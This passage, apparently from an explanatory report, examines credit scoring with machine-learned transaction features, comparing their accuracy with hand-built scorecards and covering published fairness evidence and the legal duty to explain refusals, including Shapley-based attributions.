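# Fairness and reliability risks of credit scoring with machine-learned features

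## How a credit score is built, and what changes when features are learned

A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay a debt. Lenders use scores to accept or refuse applications for cards, loans and mortgages, to set interest rates, and to decide which existing customers may borrow more. A statistical model calculates the score, and its inputs, called features, have long been items that a person chose and could name. FICO, the company behind the best-known American scores, weights payment history at about 35%, amounts owed at about 30%, length of credit history at about 15% and new credit at about 10%.

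Some lenders now produce some of their features by training a neural network, a model with a very large number of adjustable weights, on raw records of individual purchases, transfers, salary payments and repayments. The network turns each customer's records into a list of numbers, which the lender uses to predict default. This list is called a learned feature, or embedding, and its individual numbers have no names. A hand-built feature, by contrast, is a named input that follows a rule somebody wrote down, such as average card spending over three months.

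### From old loans to a decision

Before predicting default, a lender has to define it, usually as being 90 days behind on payments. According to *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (2019), banks had settled on that threshold long before the Basel II accord, a set of international rules on bank capital, standardised it to some degree. The paper also repeats an older criticism that any such threshold is partly arbitrary, so refining a model to predict it is of doubtful value.

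The definition of default depends on the observation period as well as the number of days late. Ramadorai (2023), presenting research on 9.4 million US mortgages, counted borrowers as defaulters if they fell 90 days behind within three years of taking out the loan. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025), a study at the digital bank Nubank, looked for customers who were 65 days late six months after the date of the score. A borrower who pays for a year and then stops is a defaulter by the mortgage definition but a good customer by Nubank's, so accuracy figures from the two settings measure different things.

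The lender uses this definition to label old accounts good or bad, then fits a formula that estimates the probability of default from what it knew when it made each lending decision. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the credit card manual for bank examiners at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), describes a normal sample as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applications. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have paid, so modellers make assumptions about their outcomes (reject inference) to avoid building a model on accepted customers alone.

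The lender then sets a cutoff, the score below which it refuses applicants. Suppose a loan earns 100 if the customer repays and loses 900 if the customer defaults. Nine repaid loans cover one default, so the lender breaks even at a default probability of 10% and would refuse anyone riskier. A looser cutoff brings in more customers but also more losses, and each bank decides how to balance the two. According to the FDIC, some banks send applicants near the cutoff to a member of staff. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which summarises what 13 banks told it, reports that AI models mostly support a human decision, but that lenders often automate decisions on small retail loans.

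### A scorecard in three lines

The traditional model is the scorecard, a logistic regression in which each named input adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two scorecards from a public data set of 150,000 borrowers. The three lines below are from the one they made by hand.

| Input | Points |
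|---|---|
| Share of card and credit-line limits in use | up to 10%: +26; 10–30%: +16; 30–60%: 0; 60–90%: −15; 90% or more: −27 |
| Payments 30–59 days late in the last two years | none: +8; one: −14; two or more: −29 |
| Monthly income | up to 3,000: −3; 3,000–5,000: −2; 5,000–7,000: 0; 7,000–10,000: +2; 10,000 or more: +5; not stated: +2 |

In this example, every applicant starts at 600. Someone who uses 85% of their available credit (−15 points), has one late payment (−14) and earns 6,000 a month (0) scores 571. Someone with the same income who uses 20% and has never paid late scores 624. Every 20 points double the odds of repayment, meaning the number of people who repay for each one who defaults. The second applicant scores 53 points higher, so their odds of repayment are about 6.3 times as high (2 to the power 53/20).

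The points come from a regression of the form

ln(odds of repayment) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where each x stands for one input and the data fix the weights w. Poretschkin and Naeven first cut every input into bands. For each band they took its share among repayers, divided it by its share among defaulters, and used the logarithm of that ratio as x. Credit analysts call this the weight of evidence. Borrowers with two or more late payments, for instance, are about 6.7 times as common among defaulters as among repayers, which taken alone would cost them 55 points. The regression takes off only 29, because other lines of the full scorecard, such as the one for longer delays, carry much of the same information.

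Anyone can check a scorecard by hand. Its weakness is that it gives each value of a feature the same weight in every borrower's file. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a person who uses 85% of their available credit. The scorecard assigns that figure the same weight of evidence whether the file shows fifteen years without a missed payment or two years with many recent arrears.

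Gradient-boosted trees remove that restriction. A decision tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether credit use is above 60% and, if so, whether the file is less than three years old, and then outputs a number. The algorithm builds a small tree, fits another to the errors that remain, and repeats this, often for hundreds of rounds. The score is the sum of all the trees' outputs. Heavy credit use can now lower the score much more for a borrower with a thin, new file than for one with a long, clean file. However, nobody can print the model as a table of points any more.

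Tree-based models have become common in banking. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) found that the 13 banks in the ECB's sample relied mainly on these models for credit scoring and used neural networks mostly for fraud detection. The sample is small and the ECB warns against generalising from it, but it suggests that learned features are still the exception in European lending.

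### Measuring how well a score ranks people

Most comparisons of scoring models use one figure, the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

For example, a model might have scored five past customers, two who defaulted (540 and 590) and three who repaid (570, 620 and 650). They form six pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, and the model ranks a pair correctly if it gave the defaulter the lower score. It ranked every pair correctly except the defaulter at 590 and the repayer at 570, so its AUC is five out of six, or about 0.83. The hand-made scorecard of Poretschkin and Naeven reached an AUC of 0.850 on borrowers it had not been fitted to, and a version in which an algorithm chose the bands and the inputs reached 0.852.

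A model with a good AUC can still have two problems. First, when defaulters are rare, many of the people with the worst scores may be people who would have repaid. The same two scorecards had an average precision of only 0.36 and 0.37, which is roughly the share of true defaulters among the applicants ranked riskiest, averaged over possible cutoffs. Second, AUC depends only on order, so a model can rank people well while its probabilities are badly off. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) presents a scorecard from a population in which 52% defaulted, whereas the textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* puts default rates in prime retail lending at 2 to 10%. A lender that moved such a score from the first population to the second might keep most of the ranking, but it would have to recalibrate the score by matching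 each level to the default rate it observes.

### One month of transactions, two routes

An applicant's bank account for March might show a salary of 2,400 arriving on the 1st and rent of 900 leaving on the 2nd. Two supermarket trips cost 80 and 60. A card payment of 40 goes out four days late, and an electricity bill of 120 is paid a week late. On the 27th, a payday lender deposits 300.

In the traditional approach, an analyst has written two rules. "Average spending" is the total of the outgoing payments divided by their number, or 1,200 / 5 = 240. "Number of late payments" is 2. Only these two figures, not the seven transactions themselves, go into the scorecard or the trees. The payday loan affects neither figure because it is incoming money. An analyst who suspected that payday loans matter could add a rule for them, and lenders accumulate many rules this way. The model that Braithwaite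 and colleagues set out to improve had 291 named features, some summarizing transactions and others coming from outside sources such as credit bureaus.

With learned features, a network replaces the hand-written rules. It processes all seven transactions in order, with their amounts, dates and descriptions, and returns a list of numbers such as 0.31, −1.20 and 0.07. The versions trained at Nubank return 256 or 1,024 numbers. Training adjusts the network's weights until these lists help predict what customers do next and whether they default. The payday loan may have slightly changed forty of the numbers, but no single number represents the payday loan or the late payment.

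A lender might want learned features because summary statistics lose the order of events. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) uses American Express records of 458,913 customers, with up to 13 monthly statements each. Its hand-built baseline reduces each series to five figures: the last value, the mean, the minimum, the maximum and the standard deviation. All five are the same for a card balance that runs 0, 400, 800, 400 over four months and one that runs 800, 400, 0, 400. But the first customer ran up a debt and has paid back half of it, while the second cleared a debt and has begun to borrow again.

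### A new formula or new features

A lender that replaces its scorecard with a transaction model (a neural network trained on sequences of raw financial events and then adapted to tasks such as predicting default) adopts both a more flexible formula and features that no person designed. A lender can easily make one change without the other, though discussions of "AI in lending" tend to conflate them. For example, boosted trees trained on the usual named inputs use a new formula with old features. Poretschkin and Naeven make the same distinction in their work on which scoring systems count as AI under the European Union's AI Act. They grade systems by how much the data determine, and they place models that build their own features a full level above decision trees.

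The Nubank work gives a rough measure of each change. When Braithwaite and colleagues replaced boosted trees with a neural network but kept the named features, AUC rose by only 0.08% in relative terms. When they also let a network compute features from the raw transactions, the gain over the trees was 1.25%. If the trees' AUC were 0.80, for example, that gain would raise it to 0.81. They added no new source of data, and some of the 291 named features already summarised transactions, so nearly all of the improvement came from information the summaries had left out. This agrees with the general experience reported in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* that trees usually beat neural networks on tables of named features, while networks do better on sequences, text and other inputs with a structure that trees cannot exploit.

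A lender can also enrich the inputs while keeping the formula simple. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) points out that the usual behaviour variables are all functions of three underlying quantities: the type of each account, its balance and its credit limit. Its model is a logistic regression whose inputs are whole curves showing how such variables move within the month. It predicted default significantly better than an ordinary logistic regression, including on an out-of-time test, meaning records from a later period than the training data, and it stayed interpretable. So lenders may be able to get part of the benefit of raw records without unnamed learned features, even if a vendor presents such features as the only way to get it.

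The distinction matters most for evidence about fairness, because most published studies test a flexible formula on named features. The best known is *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022), the mortgage study that Ramadorai presented. It compared default predictions from traditional and machine-learning models and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. In the study's simulated credit market, the gaps in interest rates widened, mainly because the formula was more flexible. Ramadorai's slides explain that if one group more often has extreme values of some input, and risk climbs steeply at the extremes, a curved formula will lead to higher rates for that group than a straight line did.

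Some of that carries over to a transaction model, which is also a flexible formula, so the same mechanism can operate inside it. But the mortgage data contained inputs such as income, loan size and credit score, and studying those inputs can't show what a network would extract from merchant names or the timing of purchases. The effect could be worse if spending patterns reveal group membership that the named inputs hid, or better if the extra detail separates safe from risky borrowers within a group whose named features look uniformly poor. The remedies don't transfer neatly either. Poretschkin and Naeven could keep age out of their scorecard by deleting a column, but a list of 1,024 unnamed numbers has no age column to delete.

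### Three risks

US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused, but lenders that use learned features may struggle to do so, and outsiders may struggle to check the reasons they give. A model fitted to last year's spending can lose accuracy when customers change their habits, payment apps or jobs. A model may also serve some groups worse than others without anyone at the lender intending it.

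American law has two terms for that last risk. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age; a lender that took ten points off every woman's score would be doing this openly. Bank Director's *AI executive order raise new questions for fair lending compliance* describes disparate impact as a bad outcome for a protected group from a policy that is neutral on its face and lacks a legitimate business purpose. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has lived at the same address for less than three years, and the rule turns away far more applicants from one ethnic group than from another. That gap alone does not establish disparate impact, because the lender can justify the rule if short residence predicts default well and no rule with a smaller gap would serve the purpose. If short residence does not predict default, the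 rule is a clear case of disparate impact. The federal consumer finance regulator dropped the concept from its credit-discrimination rules in 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported.

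## How models learn credit features from raw records, and what they gain

Hand-built features work, but they take a lot of work to maintain. Branch's *From Rules to Representation* (2026), an engineering article from a digital lender, describes how engineers write separate code for each kind of event, such as a salary, a loan instalment or a cash withdrawal, to compute counts, shares, recency and regularity over several time windows. Twenty kinds of event, five statistics and three windows already make 300 features. Branch's engineers wanted to know whether one compact learned list could replace the old features, though they had no complaint about how those features performed.

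Nubank has tried this on a very large scale, with a model it calls nuFormer.

### One payment as a row of tokens

nuFormer is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. A chatbot's tokens are mostly fragments of words, and Braithwaite and colleagues needed an equivalent for payments. Take the payday loan from the March account described earlier: 300 arriving on the 27th, which in 2026 was a Friday. If the bank statement described it as QUICKCASH LOAN, it might become these eight tokens:

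| Part of the record | Token | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | money in | 2 |
| Amount | bucket 12 | 21 |
| Month | March | 12 |
| Day | 27 | 31 |
| Weekday | Friday | 7 |
| Description | QUICK, CASH, LOAN | thousands of word fragments |

Bucketing discards the exact amount. If bucket 12 runs from 250 to 400, loans of 300 and 390 look identical to the model. The description is kept almost whole, whereas lenders that build features by hand often drop it because free text is hard to turn into a category.

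Real transactions take 14 tokens on average. nuFormer handles at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 146 transactions. Written as ordinary text with field names, each transaction would take about 55 tokens, and only 37 would fit. Even 146 transactions cover only about a month for someone who pays by card five times a day.

Because the network can read only a limited number of records at once, adding more data can lower its accuracy. In a test with smaller models, Nubank found that adding a third source of transactions to the other two lowered accuracy because its records displaced more useful ones. People therefore still decide which records the network gets, even though they no longer write the features.

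### Two rounds of training

The first round does not involve default at all. The network works through each customer's history and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its penalty for one history is

−ln p(token 1) − ln p(token 2, given token 1) − ln p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) − …

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a customer's rent has left the account on the 2nd of every month. If the network gives "day 2" a probability of 0.5 when the next rent payment is due, the penalty for that token is 0.69. If it gives only 0.05, the penalty is 3.0. Training adjusts the weights to bring the total down, over roughly 500 billion tokens in Nubank's case. A network can only do well at this by keeping track of paydays, regular bills and spending habits, which is also the sort of information a lender wants.

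Nubank uses the list of numbers that the network computes at the last token as the customer's learned feature, because the network has processed the whole history only at that point.

The second round uses past defaults. Nubank could have added the list to its boosted trees as extra columns, and it tested that option. The drawback is that trees cannot help to improve the list. A neural network learns by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error, and a tree's yes-or-no splits offer no such slope to follow. So Braithwaite and colleagues replaced the trees with a second neural network that processes the named features. A small final network combines its output with the transformer's list and returns a probability of default. An error on one customer now leads to corrections in all three parts. (To save memory, Nubank freezes the transformer's original weights in this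 round and trains a small set of added ones.)

### What Nubank gained, and what it kept

The training data had 203 million rows, each describing one customer on one date, so the same person can appear many times. Another 2 million rows from a separate period formed the test set. The task was to predict whether an existing customer would default after a credit limit increase, which is easier for a transaction model than assessing a new customer's first application. The baseline was LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, with the bank's 291 named features.

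The 1.25% gain reported earlier came from joint training. Training the transformer on default first and then giving its learned features to the trees produced a 0.97% gain. The comparison slightly favors joint training, because the transformer in the two-step version learned about default from only a fifth of the rows. Still, most of the gain came from adding the learned features rather than from joint training.

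Braithwaite and colleagues put nuFormer's 1.25% gain at three times the usual improvement from a successful new model. The advantage held in tests on later months. Nubank now uses nuFormer for all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people, and recalculates their scores daily, which takes about five hours on 60 high-end graphics processors. The bank also credits the model with a 32% improvement in a "long-term surrogate metric", but it doesn't define the metric, so outsiders can't convert the figure into a reduction in defaults.

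Banks revise raw transaction records later, for example when a pending payment is reversed, so a model trained on the revised version learns from information the lender did not have at the time. Nubank found that early repayments of buy-now-pay-later loans had changed the dates on older records, which leaked future information into the training data. It now trains on each transaction as it stood on the scoring date.

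The team trained cut-down versions on 10 million rows to see what each part contributes. The last column below gives the results as AUCs, assuming the joint model scored 0.810.

| Version | AUC compared with the joint model | Example AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Named features only | −0.96% | 0.802 |
| Transactions only | −2.83% | 0.787 |
| Both, with the list from the first round added to trees | −0.51% | 0.806 |
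| Both, trained jointly | – | 0.810 |

The transformer alone does surprisingly well, given that it had only about 81 transactions per customer in this test. But the comparison between the first two rows is uneven, because the named features include credit bureau scores, which carry information about debts to other lenders that may not appear in Nubank's own records. The result therefore shows that Nubank would lose accuracy if it dropped the named features altogether, but not whether the network summarises transactions better than the hand-written rules did.

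Braithwaite and colleagues also report that they could remove, with no loss, 90% of the hand-built transaction features that duplicated what the transformer had learned. The paper does not say how many of the 291 features were duplicates. Learned features have thus replaced many of Nubank's hand-built transaction summaries but hardly any of its other features. The model still uses bureau scores alongside the learned features.

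### Revolut's model and its much larger gains

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model at the financial app Revolut, trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users in 111 countries. The events include trading, messages from the company and movements within the app, as well as payments.

PRAGMA's developers train it to restore hidden parts of a record. They hide 15% of individual tokens, 10% of whole events and 10% of field types, such as every amount in a history. If April's rent is hidden, the network can use the payments from both March and May, whereas nuFormer would have only the earlier ones.

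The credit task was to predict default within the first 12 months. The largest version, with a billion weights, improved on Revolut's existing model by 12.4% in ROC-AUC (the ordinary AUC) and 130.2% in PR-AUC (explained below). The smallest, with 10 million weights, improved on it by 6.2% and 70.3%.

PRAGMA's reported gain in AUC is ten times nuFormer's, but the two models were tested on different tasks and against different baselines. Nubank's nuFormer achieved its gain without any new source of data. Revolut's PRAGMA used app activity and messages, and the paper does not specify which inputs the older credit model used. Some of PRAGMA's 12.4% gain may therefore come from extra data, and a weak older model would also make the gain look larger.

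PRAGMA also takes in a few facts about each customer, which Revolut calls profile state, such as their subscription plan, service region, balance band and date of first deposit. Adding these to the smallest model raised ROC-AUC by 4.9% and PR-AUC by 31.8% compared with events alone. If that test used the same customers and training method as the main comparison, events alone beat the older model by only about 1.2% in ROC-AUC (1.062 / 1.049) and 29% in PR-AUC. Profile state would then account for most of the small model's gain in ROC-AUC. The paper does not report the effect of each fact separately, so the contribution of service region, for example, is unknown.

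Another test bears on whether the formula or the features matter more. The researchers froze the network after its first round of training and fitted a plain linear model to its lists of numbers. For the largest version, tuning the network on actual defaults raised ROC-AUC by only 1.5% over this linear model. The linear model should therefore already beat the older model by about 10.7%. Its formula is as simple as a scorecard's, but it is no easier to interpret because its inputs have no names.

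Revolut's PRAGMA model had one clear failure in detecting money laundering, where it did 47.1% worse than the existing system. Launderers move money between accounts, but PRAGMA processes each customer's history in isolation.

### How one model can gain both 12% and 130%

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC treat rare defaults differently. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 20 will default. To catch 10 of them, the old model has to refuse 100 people, including 90 who would have repaid. A new model has to refuse only 50 people, including 40 who would have repaid.

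PR-AUC is essentially the average precision given earlier for the two scorecards, so it depends on the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. In this example, that share doubles from 10% to 20%. ROC-AUC depends on the share of good customers whom the model wrongly ranks as risky. That share falls from 90 in 980 to 40 in 980, or from about 9% to 4%, so ROC-AUC changes only modestly.

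ROC-AUC and PR-AUC also have different starting points. A ROC-AUC of 0.80 can rise by at most 25%. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the default rate, which might be 0.02, and a score that low can double several times.

*Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (Yang and Vasistha, 2026) added learned features to boosted trees, which raised ROC-AUC from 0.769 to 0.782 and PR-AUC from 0.254 to 0.281. These are relative gains of 1.6% and 10.5%, so here too the same improvement looks much larger when measured by PR-AUC.

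Revolut publishes only relative figures, citing commercial sensitivity, and Nubank also reports its AUC gains that way. This hides how good the models are. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, a 12.4% gain means that Revolut's older model scored at most 0.89, but it could have scored far lower. The uncertainty is wider for PR-AUC, where the 130% gain could be a rise from 0.05 to about 0.12, with most of the people the model ranks as riskiest repaying their loans, or from 0.30 to 0.69, with most of them defaulting. An applicant near the cutoff would have very different grounds for complaint in these two cases.

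### Changing the features and the formula separately

Nubank and Revolut changed several things at once, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues varied the features and the formula separately in *Learned Sequence Representations over Raw Credit Events for Credit-Abuse Scoring* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, 2026). They trained a transformer on sequences of credit events and used its output in place of hand-built summaries of the same events. They then ran both sets of features through two formulas, XGBoost and TabPFN. XGBoost is another boosted-tree program. TabPFN is a neural network already trained on artificial tables, so it can make predictions for a new table without further training. The figures are PR-AUCs on a later period than the training data.

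| Formula | Hand-built features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.068 | 0.147 |
| TabPFN | 0.097 | 0.141 |

Learned features more than doubled the result for XGBoost. TabPFN, the newer model, improved on XGBoost only when the features were hand-built. A lender that refused the riskiest 0.5% of applicants would catch 23.0% of the abusers using XGBoost with learned features, compared with 18.4% using TabPFN with hand-built ones.

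This is the cleanest evidence that features can matter more than the formula, but the outcome was credit abuse, which is rarer than ordinary default. Abuse may well leave a distinctive trail, such as a burst of new accounts followed by heavy borrowing, that averages would obscure. A person who defaults after losing a job may leave no such pattern, so we should not expect the doubling to carry over to default.

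### Where hand-built features hold their ground

On several public and commercial data sets, learned features do no better than hand-built ones, and sometimes do worse. Yang and Vasistha used 307,511 loan applications from the lender Home Credit, with linked records of earlier loans, instalments and card balances. They connected these records in a graph of 31 million points and trained networks that pass information along the links. The best network reached an AUC of 0.751, while LightGBM with hand-built features, such as the loan-to-income ratio, reached 0.769. The 0.782 mentioned above came from giving LightGBM both the learned and the hand-built features.

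In *LendNova*, Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues (2026) tried to do without the ready-made features that lenders have to buy from a credit bureau. Their system translates the bureau's coded records on about a million Canadians into plain English and passes the text to a language model. After six rounds of improvement, it was still 3.63% behind the bureau's own score, which had an AUC of about 0.8. The team argues that the savings could justify the approach. That may be true for a lender, but the weaker model's errors would also hurt applicants.

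A transformer and LightGBM performed almost equally on the American Express data. *A Transformer-Based Neural Network to Predict Credit Card Default* (Hu and Yeo, 2026) compares them on a competition measure that combines AUC with the share of defaulters among the riskiest 4%. Without hand-built features, the transformer averaged 0.789 and LightGBM 0.787, and the transformer led in all five splits of the data. LightGBM caught up once it had engineered features, and a combination of the two kinds of model did best, at 0.800. American Express had already condensed each month into named variables on spending, balances and late payments, so the network only had to learn how those variables changed over time, a much smaller task than learning from individual purchases.

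Learned features did better where the lender had little other data. In *An end-to-end deep learning approach to credit scoring using CNN + XGBoost*, an earlier study of a Norwegian bank, Hjelkrem, de Lange and Nesset had only 90 days of balances and transactions for each person. European open-banking rules let a lender obtain that much about a new applicant. Traditional regressions performed poorly, and the best models created their own variables from the raw data.

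Boosted trees are losing their lead even on ordinary tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of default data with named features. TabPFN-3, a recent version of the pre-trained network in the ICML study, came first with an average AUC of 0.764, while the best boosted-tree program, CatBoost, reached 0.750. The gap was widest on small samples, with 0.700 against 0.677 for 750 borrowers and 0.763 against 0.754 for 30,000. The gain comes from a better formula for using existing features, so it doesn't show whether a network can find better features in raw records.

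TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in all 14 data sets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, an error that AUC does not measure. If a lender used its probabilities without correcting them and meant to refuse anyone with a default risk above 10%, it would accept some people whose true risk was higher.

Combining hand-built and learned features is the safest choice in these studies, since it performed best at Nubank and on both the Home Credit and American Express data. It is also the least convenient choice for anyone who has to explain or audit the score, because the model then mixes named and unnamed inputs.

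### A network with readable outputs

Lenders can also let a network process the raw records but restrict what it passes to the credit model. In *CADENCE*, Wu and Huang (2026) built such a system at Slope, a company that lends to small businesses. Their transformer takes the payments between a business and one customer or supplier and estimates when the next payment will come, how large it will be, and how likely it is that the payments have stopped. Slope feeds these estimates into its existing credit model as features.

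An input might then be "an 80% chance that the largest customer has stopped paying", which a credit officer can understand and compare with the bank statement. The officer still can't see how the network arrived at 80%.

Slope previously detected regular payments with a method that looks for fixed cycles. Replacing those features with CADENCE's raised the approval rate by 18.2% at the same loss rate, or cut losses by 13.1% at the same approval rate. The network has 2.7 million weights and was trained on 47 million transactions, a tiny fraction of Revolut's data. These results come from business lending, where irregular income makes payment timing unusually informative, and the old method was a weak baseline. Still, they suggest that a lender can gain from raw records without putting numbers with no named meaning into its credit model.

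### No results by group and no reasons for applicants

Neither Braithwaite and colleagues nor Ostroukhov and colleagues report results by sex, age, race or other demographic group. They do not test whether the learned features reveal these characteristics, and they offer no method for explaining a refusal to the applicant. The abstract of the ICML study covers none of these topics, and Hu and Yeo leave bias in the data and interpretability to future work.

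A model that ranks customers better on average can still rank a small minority worse. To check for this, a lender would need to compare each group's approval rate, AUC, and predicted and actual default rates before and after the switch to learned features. Nubank and Revolut have published none of these figures, although nuFormer already affects the credit of more than 100 million people.

Yang and Vasistha give results by group for only two of their graph networks. The better one had an AUC of 0.742 for women and 0.722 for men. The other, which had an extra round of training without default data, scored 0.677 and 0.675. The gap between the sexes nearly disappeared only because the second model was worse for both, especially women. The paper has no such figures for the boosted trees or for the combined model, which a lender would be most likely to use, so it can't show whether adding learned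 features to a conventional model narrows or widens the gap between groups.

Their attempt at explanation also doesn't tell applicants everything they would need to know. When they removed the learned features for certain high-risk applicants, the predicted risk fell noticeably. This shows that the features raised those applicants' predicted risk, but not which loan or missed payment was responsible.

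## Giving an applicant the reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to send the applicant an adverse action notice. The notice must include the principal reasons for the decision or a statement of the applicant's right to ask for them, and it is not enough to give the reason as a predicted risk that was too high. The lender has the same duty when it closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses a request for a higher limit. An American bank with a model like Nubank's, which assesses existing customers, would therefore owe reasons to any customer whose request for more credit it refused.

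### What the law asks for

The reasons must be specific, and under the official comments on Regulation B they must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) interprets this as a demand for faithfulness, meaning that the explanation accurately reflects what the model did. A lender must not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But it need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be a complete reason.

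FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the research nonprofit developed in discussions with banks, describes the practical limits of refusal notices. Telling applicants that they did not meet the lender's internal standards is too vague. Regulators discourage giving more than four or five reasons because a long list would overload the reader. Notices should deter discrimination, help people find errors in their records and show them what to improve. But if a past bankruptcy was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must name it, even though the applicant can do nothing about it.

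The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers these rules, confirmed in Circular 2022-03 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex models. It then warned lenders in Circular 2023-03 that in many circumstances they could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the sample forms, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). The CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025. Shanklin and colleagues note that neither the withdrawal nor the bureau's 2026 revision of other parts of Regulation B changed the statute or the official comments. Lenders still may not tick the closest item on the sample list if the model did not use it.

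The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit bureau makes such a decision when it calculates a score automatically and a lender draws strongly on it. A bureau therefore can't avoid the duty to provide this information just because the lender formally makes the decision.

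The second ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, case C-203/22, came in February 2025, after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must weigh the company's interest against the customer's.

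Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* that this right covers credit scoring because the Act classes it as high-risk. Unlike an American notice, which can just name a few factors, a European explanation also has to describe how the system reached its result.

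### Dividing the gap between two applicants

A scorecard makes the reasons easy to find. Suppose the lender refuses the applicant who scored 571 in the earlier example and compares that applicant with the one who scored 624, called the reference applicant. Credit use accounts for 31 points of the 53-point gap (−15 against +16), and late payments account for the other 22 (−14 against +8). This division of the gap among the inputs is called an attribution, and here it requires only subtraction.

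Subtraction is not enough for boosted trees or neural networks, where the effect of one input can depend on the rest of the record. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, adapted a method that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. With K players, the share of player k is

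φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S and k) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of players that excludes k, |S| is the number of players in the set, and v(S) is what they achieve together. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S arrive before k. Player k's share is therefore the average amount that k adds on arrival, over all orders.

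In the baseline version for refusals, the players are the inputs. To find v(S), the lender takes the reference applicant's record, replaces the inputs in S with the refused applicant's values, and runs the model on this hybrid. Nair and colleagues work with the log-odds of default, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With only two inputs there are two orders, and the first input's share is

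½ [f(D, D) − f(A, D)] + ½ [f(D, A) − f(A, A)]

where f is the model's output, D marks a value from the declined applicant and A one from the approved reference. The shares always add up to the whole gap between the two applicants.

### When the largest shares are not the most useful reasons

Shanklin and colleagues use an example with four factors to show how this can go wrong. A short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The calculation assigns the full 4 to whichever of the first two factors it switches second. Each comes second in half of all orders, so each receives 2.

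| Factor | Attribution | Fall in log-odds if the lender corrects this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and recent applications, but correcting the credit use figure alone would help the applicant more than correcting either of those. If the bureau had misreported that figure, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

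Ranking factors by the last column isn't a full solution. Suppose the model instead adds 4 if either the history is short or credit use is high. Correcting only one of them would leave the penalty in place, so neither factor would appear on the notice. The Shapley shares are again 2 and 2. Correcting a single factor with a Shapley share of 2 could therefore remove the entire penalty or none of it.

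Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different meanings of "principal reason". Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in Regulation B that settles whether it means the largest share of the gap or the most consequential fault in the record. A lender could at least look for refusals where the two rankings disagree. This would take almost no extra computation, because an exact Shapley calculation already runs the model on every hybrid record used in the last column.

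### The choice of reference applicant

Regulation B also lets lenders choose whom they compare a refused applicant with. The official comments give two examples: the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the average of all applicants. According to FinRegLab, many lenders use approved applicants, some use all applicants, and others measure how far the applicant fell below the highest score the model can give.

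Sudjianto and Burakov tested how much the choice of reference applicants matters. They simulated credit bureau records, trained boosted trees on them and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each refused applicant with 50 reference applicants who had only just passed. In one version, they drew the 50 at random from this group. In the other, they picked the 50 most similar to the refused applicant, measured by how often the model's trees sorted both records into the same final branch.

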